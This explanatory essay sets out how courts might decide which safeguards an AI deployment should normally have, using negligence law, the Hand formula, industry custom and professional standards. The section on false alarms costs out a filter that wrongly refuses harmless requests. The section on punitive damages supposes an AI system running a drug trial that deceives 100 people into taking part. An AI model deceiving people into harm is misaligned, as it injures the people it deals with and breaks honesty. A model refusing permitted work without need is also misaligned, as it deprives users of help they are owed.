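# How to decide which safeguards an AI deployment should normally have

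## What a safeguard baseline is and why AI deployments lack a settled one

A safeguard baseline is the set of safeguards that a court, regulator or company compares a particular AI deployment against. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from the system, such as a filter, an age check, a warning, a monitoring process or human review. The developer is the company that builds or trains the AI model. The deployer is the company or person that uses the system or offers it to others, and one company can be both. A departure is any difference between a deployment's safeguards and the baseline, and much of the argument after an accident is about whether the company had a good reason for it.

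AI companies in the United States have no equivalent of the federal safety standards that car makers can look up. In *Negligence & AI*, a litigator's survey of the early lawsuits, Och (2026) expects courts to piece together a benchmark from industry practices, internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and after-the-fact judgments about what precautions a company could have taken.

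### Three meanings of "normal"

People use "normal" in three senses when they talk about safeguards. It can mean industry custom, or what companies in a field commonly do, written down or not. It can mean what the law requires. Or it can mean what the risk justifies, given how likely and serious the harm is and what it costs to prevent.

A 1966 car case, *Evans v. General Motors*, shows how these can differ. A person died in a broadside collision in a car with an X-shaped frame. Other cars at the time generally had a perimeter frame, according to a later opinion, *Rutherford v. Chrysler Motors*, and the plaintiff claimed that one would have given better protection. General Motors fell short of custom, but it did not fall short of the law, because a divided appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to design for collisions at all. The court therefore never considered whether the risk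 justified the stronger frame.

Omitting an age check from a companion chatbot is normal by custom if most rival services also lack one, and normal by law if no statute requires it. The danger to children may still justify the check.

### Negligence and design defects

Negligence is legal fault for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out the elements that an injured person has to prove, each as more likely than not:

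- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person some care. Modern courts usually define this broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires of someone in the defendant's position.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the careless conduct, and the connection between the two was not too remote or unforeseeable.
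- Harm: someone suffered an actual injury, typically to body or property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but has not committed negligence.

The baseline matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach. A missing safeguard must also meet the causation test. For example, if a service had no age check but the injured user was an adult, the missing check did not cause the injury.

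Courts judge breach by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) traces this test to the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A man kept a hayrick despite his neighbours' repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. The hay caught fire by itself, and the flames damaged nearby buildings. The court held him liable even though he had believed the hay was safe. He had ignored farmers' common practice for storing hay, though no trade body had published a standard for it.

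The test is objective, so inexperience is no excuse. Choi compares it to driving, where a newly licensed teenager must take the same care as a professional racer. An unpaid hobbyist who builds an AI model would likewise have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, though not the latest research that few have put into practice. The test also concerns how people should behave, which may differ from how they usually do, so custom alone cannot settle the matter. American lawyers associate this point with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios.

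A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. Depending on the state, the injured person has to show that the product was less safe than consumers would expect, that its risks outweighed its usefulness, or that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. In a negligence suit over a chatbot, lawyers would argue about whether the company tested it properly and acted on users' complaints, while in a design-defect suit they would argue about the chatbot's design, including whether a feasible version with better protections would have prevented the harm.

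The distinction affects what evidence a jury can hear. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that a manufacturer could not defend its product's design by showing that it met industry standards or government regulations. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's behaviour. Other states do admit it, as Hurwitz and Lu report, so proof of "normal" practice that is central to a case in one state can be inadmissible in another. In most places the two claims differ less than this suggests because, as Choi notes, most product liability law now also relies on ideas of reasonableness. It is also unclear whether an AI system that its maker hosts and continually adjusts is a product or a service.

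### Floors and ceilings

A baseline can be a floor or a ceiling. A floor is the least a company must do. Falling below it counts against the company, but meeting it does not prove the company did enough. For example, many places require headlights at night. A driver without them has almost certainly breached the standard of care, but a driver who has them on can still be negligent by speeding in fog. A ceiling is the most the law can demand of a company, so meeting it is enough.

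American courts nearly always treat industry standards as floors at most. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 cases that discuss such standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive, while noncompliance was rarely enough by itself. Their sample is not comprehensive, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of frequencies. Standards sometimes act as ceilings, mainly where a legislature has made them so or where federal law displaces state claims. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms want standards partly to protect themselves from future lawsuits. Standards are unlikely to provide that protection unless a legislature specifically grants it.

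### How earlier technologies got their norms

In most technologies, formal standards arrived late. Hurwitz and Lu describe a recurring sequence in which accidents reveal weaknesses in a design, litigation makes them public, industry writes down better practices, and courts come to treat those practices as part of reasonable care. Railways, cars and medical X-rays broadly followed this sequence, although lawsuits did not always drive the change.

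American railway workers in the nineteenth century joined cars by hand with a "link and pin" coupler, stepping between cars that were often moving. According to McDonald's government history, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), one in nine trainmen was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. By then, states had passed conflicting safety laws, and a trade body, the Master Car Builders' Association, had begun studies towards a common coupler standard. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act that year, requiring automatic couplers and power brakes. The act took full effect in 1900, after several extensions.

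Injuries from coupling fell from 8,753 in 1893 to 3,116 in 1908, even as the workforce grew. The rate fell from about 49 injuries per thousand trainmen to about 11. These figures are rough, since railways had no uniform way of reporting accidents for most of the period. The Act also doesn't account for the whole drop. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the railways had started installing the new equipment after 1888 because it also raised productivity.

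Aldrich's account also casts doubt on the role of litigation. Courts usually turned injured workers away if they had accepted the risk, if a fellow employee was to blame or if they were partly at fault. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's pay, so accidents cost employers little. Pressure for the Act came from a small group of regulators, workers and managers, and from the first national accident statistics, which the Interstate Commerce Commission published in 1889 and 1890. The courts contributed more after the Act. Employers had traditionally been able to defend themselves by showing reasonable care in maintaining their equipment, but McDonald recounts that in 1908 the US Supreme Court set that defence aside in a case under the railway safety laws.

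With cars, litigation and regulation moved at about the same time. Courts had held manufacturers liable for careless construction since 1916 but were reluctant to question their designs, as in *Evans*. Two years after that decision, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on collision had driven the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that collisions were not part of a car's intended use. The court replied that they were statistically inevitable, citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. It required manufacturers to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, in keeping with the safety knowledge and technique available at the time (the "state of the art"),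 but did not require them to make cars accident-proof.

By then Congress had passed a 1966 law giving the federal government power to set vehicle standards. Head rests, energy-absorbing steering wheels and safety belts followed. The CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a public health history, reports a death rate of 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. Safer vehicles explain only part of the drop, because roads and drivers' habits also improved.

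X-rays went into medical use almost as soon as Wilhelm Roentgen announced them in 1895, and injuries soon followed. One injury led to *Henslin v. Wheaton*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1904. A man who thought he had inhaled a gold tooth crown had several X-rays to find it, and about two weeks later a painful burn appeared on his back. He claimed that the doctors had exposed him for too long with the tube too close to his body. The court observed that nobody had yet set a rule of care for X-rays, so it applied its existing rule for physicians, which required the reasonable care and skill usual among those in good standing. It also decided that the doctors could not insist that only physicians of their own school of medicine judge their technique.

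Written guidance took longer. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) dates the first guidelines to 1913, when the German Roentgen Society issued them in response to the deaths of radiologists. British recommendations followed in 1915 and 1921. An international commission first met in 1928 and set a daily dose limit for workers in 1934, nearly forty years after Roentgen's discovery. US federal law provided for performance standards for radiation-emitting products only in 1968. The early guidelines were meant to protect the people operating the machines, so a burned patient who sued in those years would have got little help from them and still had to rely on the general rule of reasonable care.

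### Why AI is different

AI has reversed this order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) both published frameworks for managing AI risk in 2023, well before engineers had agreed on how to make these systems safe or even how to measure their safety. Hurwitz and Lu call this a "standards-first" approach and attribute it to regulatory anxiety and a sense of urgency. They admit they have not tested their intuition that this approach is historically unusual, but it fits the three technologies above, where people were hurt for years before anyone codified a standard.

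The order matters because a standard normally gets its authority from experience. Courts give weight to an old engineering rule because it reflects what many people learned from many failures. A new AI framework has much less experience behind it, so following it is weaker evidence of reasonable care than following a mature engineering code. The framework's omission of a safeguard is also weak evidence about whether that safeguard was necessary.

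Both sides in a lawsuit can exploit the lack of a settled baseline. Och expects defendants to say that no settled standard existed at the time and that the plaintiff is judging them with hindsight. Plaintiffs may present a company's own policies and public promises as the standard it failed to meet. A company that never carried out its ambitious policies could therefore be worse off than one that promised less.

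Frequent updates make it hard to say which version of a system, and which date, a court should consider. Product cases traditionally focus on the moment of manufacture or sale, but an AI model may change many times after release. If a company adds a filter a month after an injury, the plaintiff will say this proves the filter was possible earlier. The company will say that using the update against it punishes it for improving its product. Updates can also make causation harder to establish, because the parties first have to determine which version the injured person was using. Cases often take years, and the technology and the usual safeguards may both have changed by the time they are resolved.

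Hurwitz and Lu question what "industry practice" means when a handful of companies set it, as in AI. In a trade with thousands of members, a common practice reflects many separate decisions. With so few leading AI firms, one company's decision to add or drop a safeguard could shift the supposed norm, and an omission they all shared would look normal however dangerous it was. AI engineers also lack the licensing and self-regulation of doctors, which gives courts less reason to defer to their customs.

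Choi is more hopeful about agreement because the developer community is small and difficult to enter, and its commercially successful systems rely on similar machine learning methods. But most of the agreement Choi describes is about how to build capable models. Developers can use nearly identical training methods and still disagree about whether a chatbot should verify its users' ages or when a person should review its conversations. In ordinary software, long efforts to define "reasonable" development practices have left the field divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Choi therefore suggests that, while AI practices are still changing, courts might do better to judge developers by the established customs of their field, as they judge doctors. That would allow for several competing approaches, but it would also give the leading firms more influence over the standard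 that courts apply to them.

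## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents

Courts can use cost-benefit reasoning to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. This gives them a baseline that does not depend on what the leading AI firms do. American lawyers usually start from the Hand formula, named after Learned Hand, the appeals judge who set it out in a 1947 decision about a sunken barge.

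### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. Men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding it, and soon afterwards it broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) found that two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking.

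Hand reasoned that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent when:

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges about, which raised P. The burden included the bargee's need to go ashore sometimes, as well as his wages. Hand put no figures on any of this. He ruled narrowly that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse for being away, and left open whether custom should decide the matter at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

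Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, they simply consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is more useful to lawyers and judges, who can use it to organise an argument about what care was reasonable.

### Testing one safeguard at a time

A bargee on the *Anna C* probably could not have stopped it breaking loose. He could have prevented the sinking, so only that part of the loss counted in favour of having him aboard. The marginal form of the formula applies this idea to each added safeguard, given the ones already in place. A company should add the safeguard when:

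B < expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

A hypothetical chatbot has four serious incidents a year, each causing $5 million of harm. A detection filter costs $1 million a year and prevents half of the incidents. Adding human review costs another $6 million a year and prevents a further tenth of the original incidents. The table also shows the result if there are actually 16 incidents a year.

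| Added safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented with 4 incidents | Harm prevented with 16 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection filter | $1 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Human review | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |

The company needs the filter but not human review if there are four incidents, and it needs both if there are 16. The break-even point for review is 12 incidents, where it costs $6 million and prevents $6 million of harm.

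Testing the two safeguards as a package would hide this. With four incidents, the package costs $7 million and prevents $12 million of harm, so it looks worthwhile even though the filter prevents most of that harm.

The result also depends on which safeguards the company already has. Without a filter, reviewers would catch some of the incidents that the filter would have stopped. If they caught 40% of all incidents on their own, they would prevent $8 million of harm for $6 million. A company with neither safeguard could not justify skipping review by citing the $2 million figure, because that figure assumes a working filter.

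### False alarms and refused requests

The burden of a safeguard includes the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly interrupts a million harmless conversations a year, and each interruption costs the user $3 in lost time or help. The filter's burden rises from $1 million to $4 million, still well below the $10 million of harm it prevents. At $9 per interruption, the burden reaches $10 million and this filter has no net benefit, although a more precise one might.

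Some wrong refusals cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent. For example, a person in crisis might stop asking for help after the chatbot cuts them off. Those cases reduce the filter's benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, treats physical hazards the same way. If a ventilation system clears fumes from a workplace by pumping them outside, HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers.

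People who never use the product can lose out too. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but it can also help defenders protect systems that many other people rely on. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence law, these wider benefits can count towards whether a release was reasonable. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, leaves them out.

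### Risk-utility and the reasonable alternative design

Under the risk-utility test, one of the tests for a design defect, a product is defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness. This test is closely related to the Hand formula. Most courts use some form of it, according to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, is more demanding because it requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the product's benefits while reducing its risks. Sharkey reports that this requirement has not spread widely.

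In the chatbot example, the alternative design could be the same chatbot with the filter. The injured person would try to show that the filter was feasible and would have left the chatbot about as useful, so the rate of wrong refusals would also matter here. Human review is harder to present as an alternative design because staff do it after release, so someone who mainly complains about the lack of review may have a clearer case in negligence. An injured bystander may too, since Ramakrishnan warns that product liability focuses on consumers more than on other people affected.

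### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British workplace safety law weights the comparison of cost and harm in favour of safety. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a man killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. A 1911 law required mine owners to keep such roadways secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable". The Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway was prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's case notes, *Reasonably Practicable*.

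The Court of Appeal's test weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution. The owner could omit the precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike in an ordinary negligence claim, the defendant has to prove this, and showing that the burden somewhat outweighed the benefit is not enough.

With four incidents a year, human review of the hypothetical chatbot costs three times the harm it prevents. The company could leave it out under the Hand formula, but the British test would require the company to show that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm. HSE sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion. It believes the acceptable ratio should rise with the risk, though it admits no authoritative case has settled the point. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, so a start-up would face the same test as a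 large company.

When a measure costs too much to apply everywhere, HSE's guidance is to consider whether it would be practicable where the risk is highest or the cost is lowest. This step is useful under either test. For example, the chatbot company could have people review only the conversations that the filter scores as most dangerous. If this cost $1 million and prevented $1.5 million of harm, it would pass the Hand formula even though reviewing every conversation does not.

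### Unknown probabilities

Real companies rarely have figures as neat as the example's. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) doubts that judges without technical expertise can set good rules while safety practices are still changing and models behave unpredictably. The example supports part of this worry, because changing the incident count reverses the answer on human review.

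But a court often needs less precision than the formula suggests. Human review becomes worthwhile above 12 incidents, so the parties only have to establish whether the true number is above 12. An estimate of two to eight would settle the question, but if the estimate is five to 30, the result may depend on which party has the burden of proof.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that every attempt to reduce AI risk, including regulation, relies on some estimate of its size. A jury at least makes its estimate after a failure has provided new information about the system. But a failure can also look more predictable in hindsight than it was. HSE says that giving safety more weight as the risk rises partly makes up for imprecise estimates, though it notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences.

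### Foreseeable harm

Negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines how this applies to people who rely on AI advice, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool. Any diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong, so the doctor can easily foresee the general kind of harm, but often can't foresee the particular error. The tool is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so the doctor may have no good basis for deciding which of its surprising answers to reject.

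Taking more care over each answer would not help in those cases. Selbst argues that a patient injured by an undetectable error may be unable to recover damages from the doctor for negligence if the decision to use the tool was reasonable.

Better design can make some errors visible. Selbst describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often, probably because they sought help earlier and received emergency treatment, but relying on that pattern to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. Researchers noticed the problem because they had built the model to show how it used each piece of information. Selbst cautions that this kind of design reveals an error only when the error conflicts with something experts already understand.

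The company running a chatbot is in a better position than the doctor because it can foresee that some conversations will go wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones, and the Hand formula requires only the overall rate. Selbst also suggested that a system able to do almost anything might widen the range of harm that counts as foreseeable. In 2020 Selbst considered such a system many years away, but today's general-purpose models come much closer to it than the single-purpose tools in Selbst's examples.

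Ramakrishnan found no court case in which an AI developer answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Instead, developers say they took reasonable precautions. For example, OpenAI cited its testing and guardrails when sued by the family of a teenager who had died by suicide.

Liability for deliberate misuse by other people is less certain. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that experts and AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, which makes it hard to call unforeseeable. But they describe foreseeability as a flexible idea, and courts sometimes use it to avoid imposing liability that seems unfair. Some courts have also protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that was plainly foreseeable.

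### Rare catastrophic losses

A small probability of an enormous loss can justify very expensive safeguards. Weil gives the example of a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so under the Hand formula a company should spend up to that much to remove the risk. HSE would go further where many people could die at once, because it believes society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

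But a company can lose only what it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, facing a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose among three levels of safety spending. The table shows how much each step up would save society, and how much it would save the developer if the developer had to pay for any catastrophe up to the limit of its assets.

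| Safety level | Total cost | Remaining risk | Cost of this step | Saving to society | Saving to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step easily passes the Hand formula. But a developer that cared only about its own money would stop at the basic level if it had to pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a reason to do more, because it can avoid paying at all by taking reasonable care.

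The figures support this only up to a point. If the developer knew that courts would accept the advanced level, it would choose to spend the $50 million, because spending only $10 million would leave a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for an expected total of $60 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive level, the $200 million cost would exceed the developer's expected loss without it, so the threat of damages alone would not persuade the developer to adopt it. Ramakrishnan agrees that lawsuits cannot provide enough incentive against losses this large.

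Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that deploying the system had also created $2 billion of expected harm from a possible catastrophe, it could add $20 million in punitive damages for each person, 200 times their compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first.

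### Whether not deploying counts as a precaution

When no available filter or review process would make a system safe enough, the remaining precaution is not to release it. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil doubts that negligence law can require this. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies similarly narrow questions about established safety practices, and therefore favours strict liability.

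Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries question whether an activity should take place at all. Judges treat driving this way partly because society accepts its ordinary risks, but Ramakrishnan does not think society has similarly accepted the release of potentially dangerous AI systems.

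The drug case shows that Weil's limit is not absolute. It gives weaker support for keeping a widely useful AI model off the market, because the court was describing a drug that nobody should take. In the chatbot example, the filter leaves two incidents a year, which account for the remaining $10 million of harm. Shutting the chatbot down would prevent that harm, but its users and owner would lose everything it is worth to them, which will usually be much more than $10 million.

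Delaying or restricting a release causes smaller losses than abandoning it, so it is easier to justify. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it held back a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A court could compare the losses from a few months' delay with the harm that extra testing or better safeguards would have prevented, without deciding whether the model should ever exist.

### The disincentive to investigate

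These calculations depend on information that the company is usually best placed to collect. Suppose the chatbot company believes it has four incidents a year, but there is a one-in-four chance that the true number is 16. A $200,000 audit would determine the true number. If it is 16, adding human review would prevent $8 million of harm for $6 million, a net gain of $2 million. The audit's expected benefit is a quarter of that gain, or $500,000, which exceeds its cost, so the audit passes the Hand formula.

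The company may still prefer not to investigate, because a finding of 16 incidents would commit it to spending $6 million a year and give injured people evidence to use against it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from doing such research, because it can help to prove that the product caused an injury and that they knew about the danger. Knowledge of the danger can also lead to punitive damages. The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If anyone can download the model, victims will struggle to prove that a criminal used it, whereas running it on the company's own servers can leave records of its use.

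Sharkey takes the opposite view, that liability brings out information about risks. Manufacturers can have a duty to test their products and to warn about dangers they should have discovered after sale, so they can't rely on ignorance as a defence. Sharkey's main example is medicine, where lawsuits have uncovered drug hazards that were unknown at approval and given manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly. Ramakrishnan also accepts that a company can defend itself with a record of careful testing.

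The comparison with medicine is weak because American drug companies must submit clinical trial evidence before they can sell a drug, so lawsuits add to knowledge that a regulator has already forced them to produce. Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers face no comparable requirement, which leaves less to counteract their incentive to avoid looking for problems. Both arguments rest mainly on reasoning and experience with other products, not on measurements of how liability has affected safety research at AI companies.

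Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a product caused harm would become even more damaging to the company, and evidence of serious wrongdoing could still increase the award. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose harm, or do not hire independent investigators, but doubts that this would be enough. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work before anyone gets hurt.

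## Common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care

A court that lacks good figures for the Hand formula can look at which safeguards other companies use. If most of them pay for a filter, it is probably affordable and does some good. American courts accept this evidence but don't let an industry set its own legal standard. The best-known authority for this rule is a decision that Learned Hand wrote in 1932, fifteen years before he set out his formula.

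### Tugboats without radios

*The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerns two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, that were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. The weather was fair when they passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost one of its three barges off the New Jersey coast. The barges' owner was partly to blame because their pumps had failed. The harder question was whether the tugs' owner was also at fault because neither tug had a working radio.

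A working radio would have picked up weather reports from Arlington in time for the tugs to take shelter. The master of another tow learned of the morning report, saw that his barometer was falling and put in at the breakwater, and three more tows followed him. The evening report predicted even stronger winds. According to the abridged opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radio sets aboard, but these belonged to the crews and did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied or checked them.

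Only one coastal company equipped its tugs with radios. The others left the matter to their crews, so the tugs' owner had followed nearly universal practice. Judge Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts ultimately decide what care is required, and some precautions are so important that a company is not excused for omitting them just because everyone else does.

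Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case, because he found no custom either way. Some tugs had radios and others did not, although Hurwitz and Lu describe an industry custom of sailing without them. Where practice was divided, he was willing to say that the more careful companies were right. He also had reasons that did not depend on how many companies used radios. A suitable set was cheap, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

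An injured user could make a similar argument if one companion chatbot company checked its users' ages and its four main rivals did not. That company's practice would help show that age checks were possible. The user would still need evidence that the checks worked, that their cost was reasonable and that an age check would have prevented the injury.

### A landlord's old shower door

Custom can also count against a defendant who ignored it. In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass bathtub door in his rented New York apartment when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass but looked just like safety glass. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982), New York's highest court considered whether Trimarco's evidence of common practice could support a verdict against the building's owners.

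An expert testified that shatterproof materials came into common use for bathroom enclosures in the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass. The owners' managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who had to install shower glass customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, after deducting 40% for his own carelessness. An intermediate court dismissed the case, reasoning that the owners had no duty to replace the door unless a complaint or a similar accident had alerted them to the danger.

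Fuchsberg disagreed. Although the custom concerned new and replacement glass and this door was old, safety glass was cheap and easy to get, and more and more landlords were using it. A jury could therefore find that a door once considered reasonably safe no longer was. Trimarco still needed a new trial on liability because the first jury had also heard about a state law requiring safety glass. That law covered only glass installed after it took effect in July 1973, and Fuchsberg thought telling the jury about it had been unfair to the owners.

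The same reasoning could apply to a company that keeps an old chatbot running. If its competitors start adding crisis detection to their new products, a jury might find the old chatbot unreasonably unsafe without it, even if no chatbot had this feature when the old one came out.

### What common practice can prove

Fuchsberg gave several reasons for taking custom seriously, and they carry over to AI fairly directly:

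- Feasibility: if companies run a safeguard every day, it evidently works in practice. A developer will struggle to call a self-harm filter impractical when its competitors have one.
- Knowledge: a common practice gives other companies a chance to learn the safer way, so a company that missed it may have been careless in not knowing.
- Expectations: common practice helps a jury to judge what society expects. If most chatbots direct suicidal users to a helpline, people may reasonably expect the next one to do so.

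The practice does not have to be universal, but it must be fairly well defined and come from the same line of business. The trial judge in *Trimarco* told the jury that one landlord's safer practice does not establish a standard, and Fuchsberg approved that instruction. The instruction is consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand relied on the radio's cost and usefulness and did not claim that a custom existed.

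Experts often provide the evidence of industry custom, and an appeals court can order a new trial if the trial judge restricts it. In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead* (2004), a New York appeals court did so partly because the trial judge had limited the testimony of a consultant on sports and recreational safety.

A company that followed common practice can use that fact in its defence. Fuchsberg cites a case in which a railway left a switch unlocked on a temporary siding, as was customary during construction, and could rely on that custom as evidence of due care. But Fuchsberg observed that customs "run the gamut of merit", so the jury has to consider whether the custom itself was reasonable. Custom is also less useful when a deployment is unusual. For example, the filters that companies normally put on a general-purpose chatbot are weak evidence of what a chatbot for young children needs.

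### The exception for professions

Doctors, lawyers and some other professionals get more protection from custom. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that a malpractice jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from the field's customary practice, not whether the custom itself was unreasonable. The injured person usually needs an expert to establish the custom and, in many states, a certificate from a member of the profession saying that the claim has merit. A professional may even follow a school of thought that most colleagues reject. However, professionals cannot use a contract to avoid liability for malpractice.

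Choi argues that the professional standard of care can be higher or lower than ordinary care, depending on what the profession expects of its members, though many people assume it is higher. The standard exists because some patients die and some clients lose their cases even when the professional did good work, and jurors who see only the bad result may be too quick to blame the professional.

English law has a similar rule, known as the Bolam test after *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave him without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors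 disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Under Hand's approach to divided practice, a court could have sided with the doctors who used relaxants.

The House of Lords limited the Bolam test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court can reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to be rare. American courts may also be deferring less to professional practice. Choi cites the legal scholar Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually returning to the ordinary reasonable care standard even for doctors.

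### Whether AI developers should get the same treatment

Choi would apply the customary-care rule to an occupation if its work requires considerable judgement because the underlying science is uncertain, if that uncertainty makes some bad outcomes unavoidable, and if society needs the service despite those outcomes. Choi believes conventional software development meets these conditions but is less sure about AI.

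AI developers use judgement and trial and error to choose many training settings, and no theory can predict exactly which will work best. But they often have few realistic options. For example, PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, offers 21 built-in ways of scoring a model's errors during training, and developers commonly use only a few. Developers can also measure a model's error rate on a sample of test cases, while a conventional program may fail at any point that nobody tested. This gives a court more objective evidence of how careful a developer was, although Choi warns that models often do worse in the real world than in tests.

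The second condition is easier to meet. A model only approximates the world, so even competent developers will produce one that makes mistakes. Choi's main doubt in 2024 was whether society needed AI services in the way it needs doctors. Choi compares AI to early aviation, which the first *Restatement of Torts* classed as an "ultrahazardous" activity in 1938, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Operators faced strict liability, and Choi favours the same for AI in the short term. Once AI becomes part of everyday life, Choi would apply ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on baseline standards, and customary care where they cannot.

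This is tougher on AI companies than Choi's approach because it adds the condition that society must need the service. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* suggested that courts might judge developers by custom while their practices are still changing. AI has become more common since Choi wrote. In July 2026, Inforrm, a media law blog, described people and organisations as increasingly using generative AI in everyday activities and business processes. By Choi's reasoning, wider use strengthens the case for moving away from strict liability. Whether it also justifies deferring to the industry is less clear, since most people could manage without a companion chatbot more easily than without a doctor.

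Choi's argument is also mainly about building models. A jury may need experts to explain why a developer chose a particular training method, but it can understand a decision to skip age checks or cut the number of human reviewers. Even if courts deferred to developers on training, they would have less reason to defer on safeguards like these.

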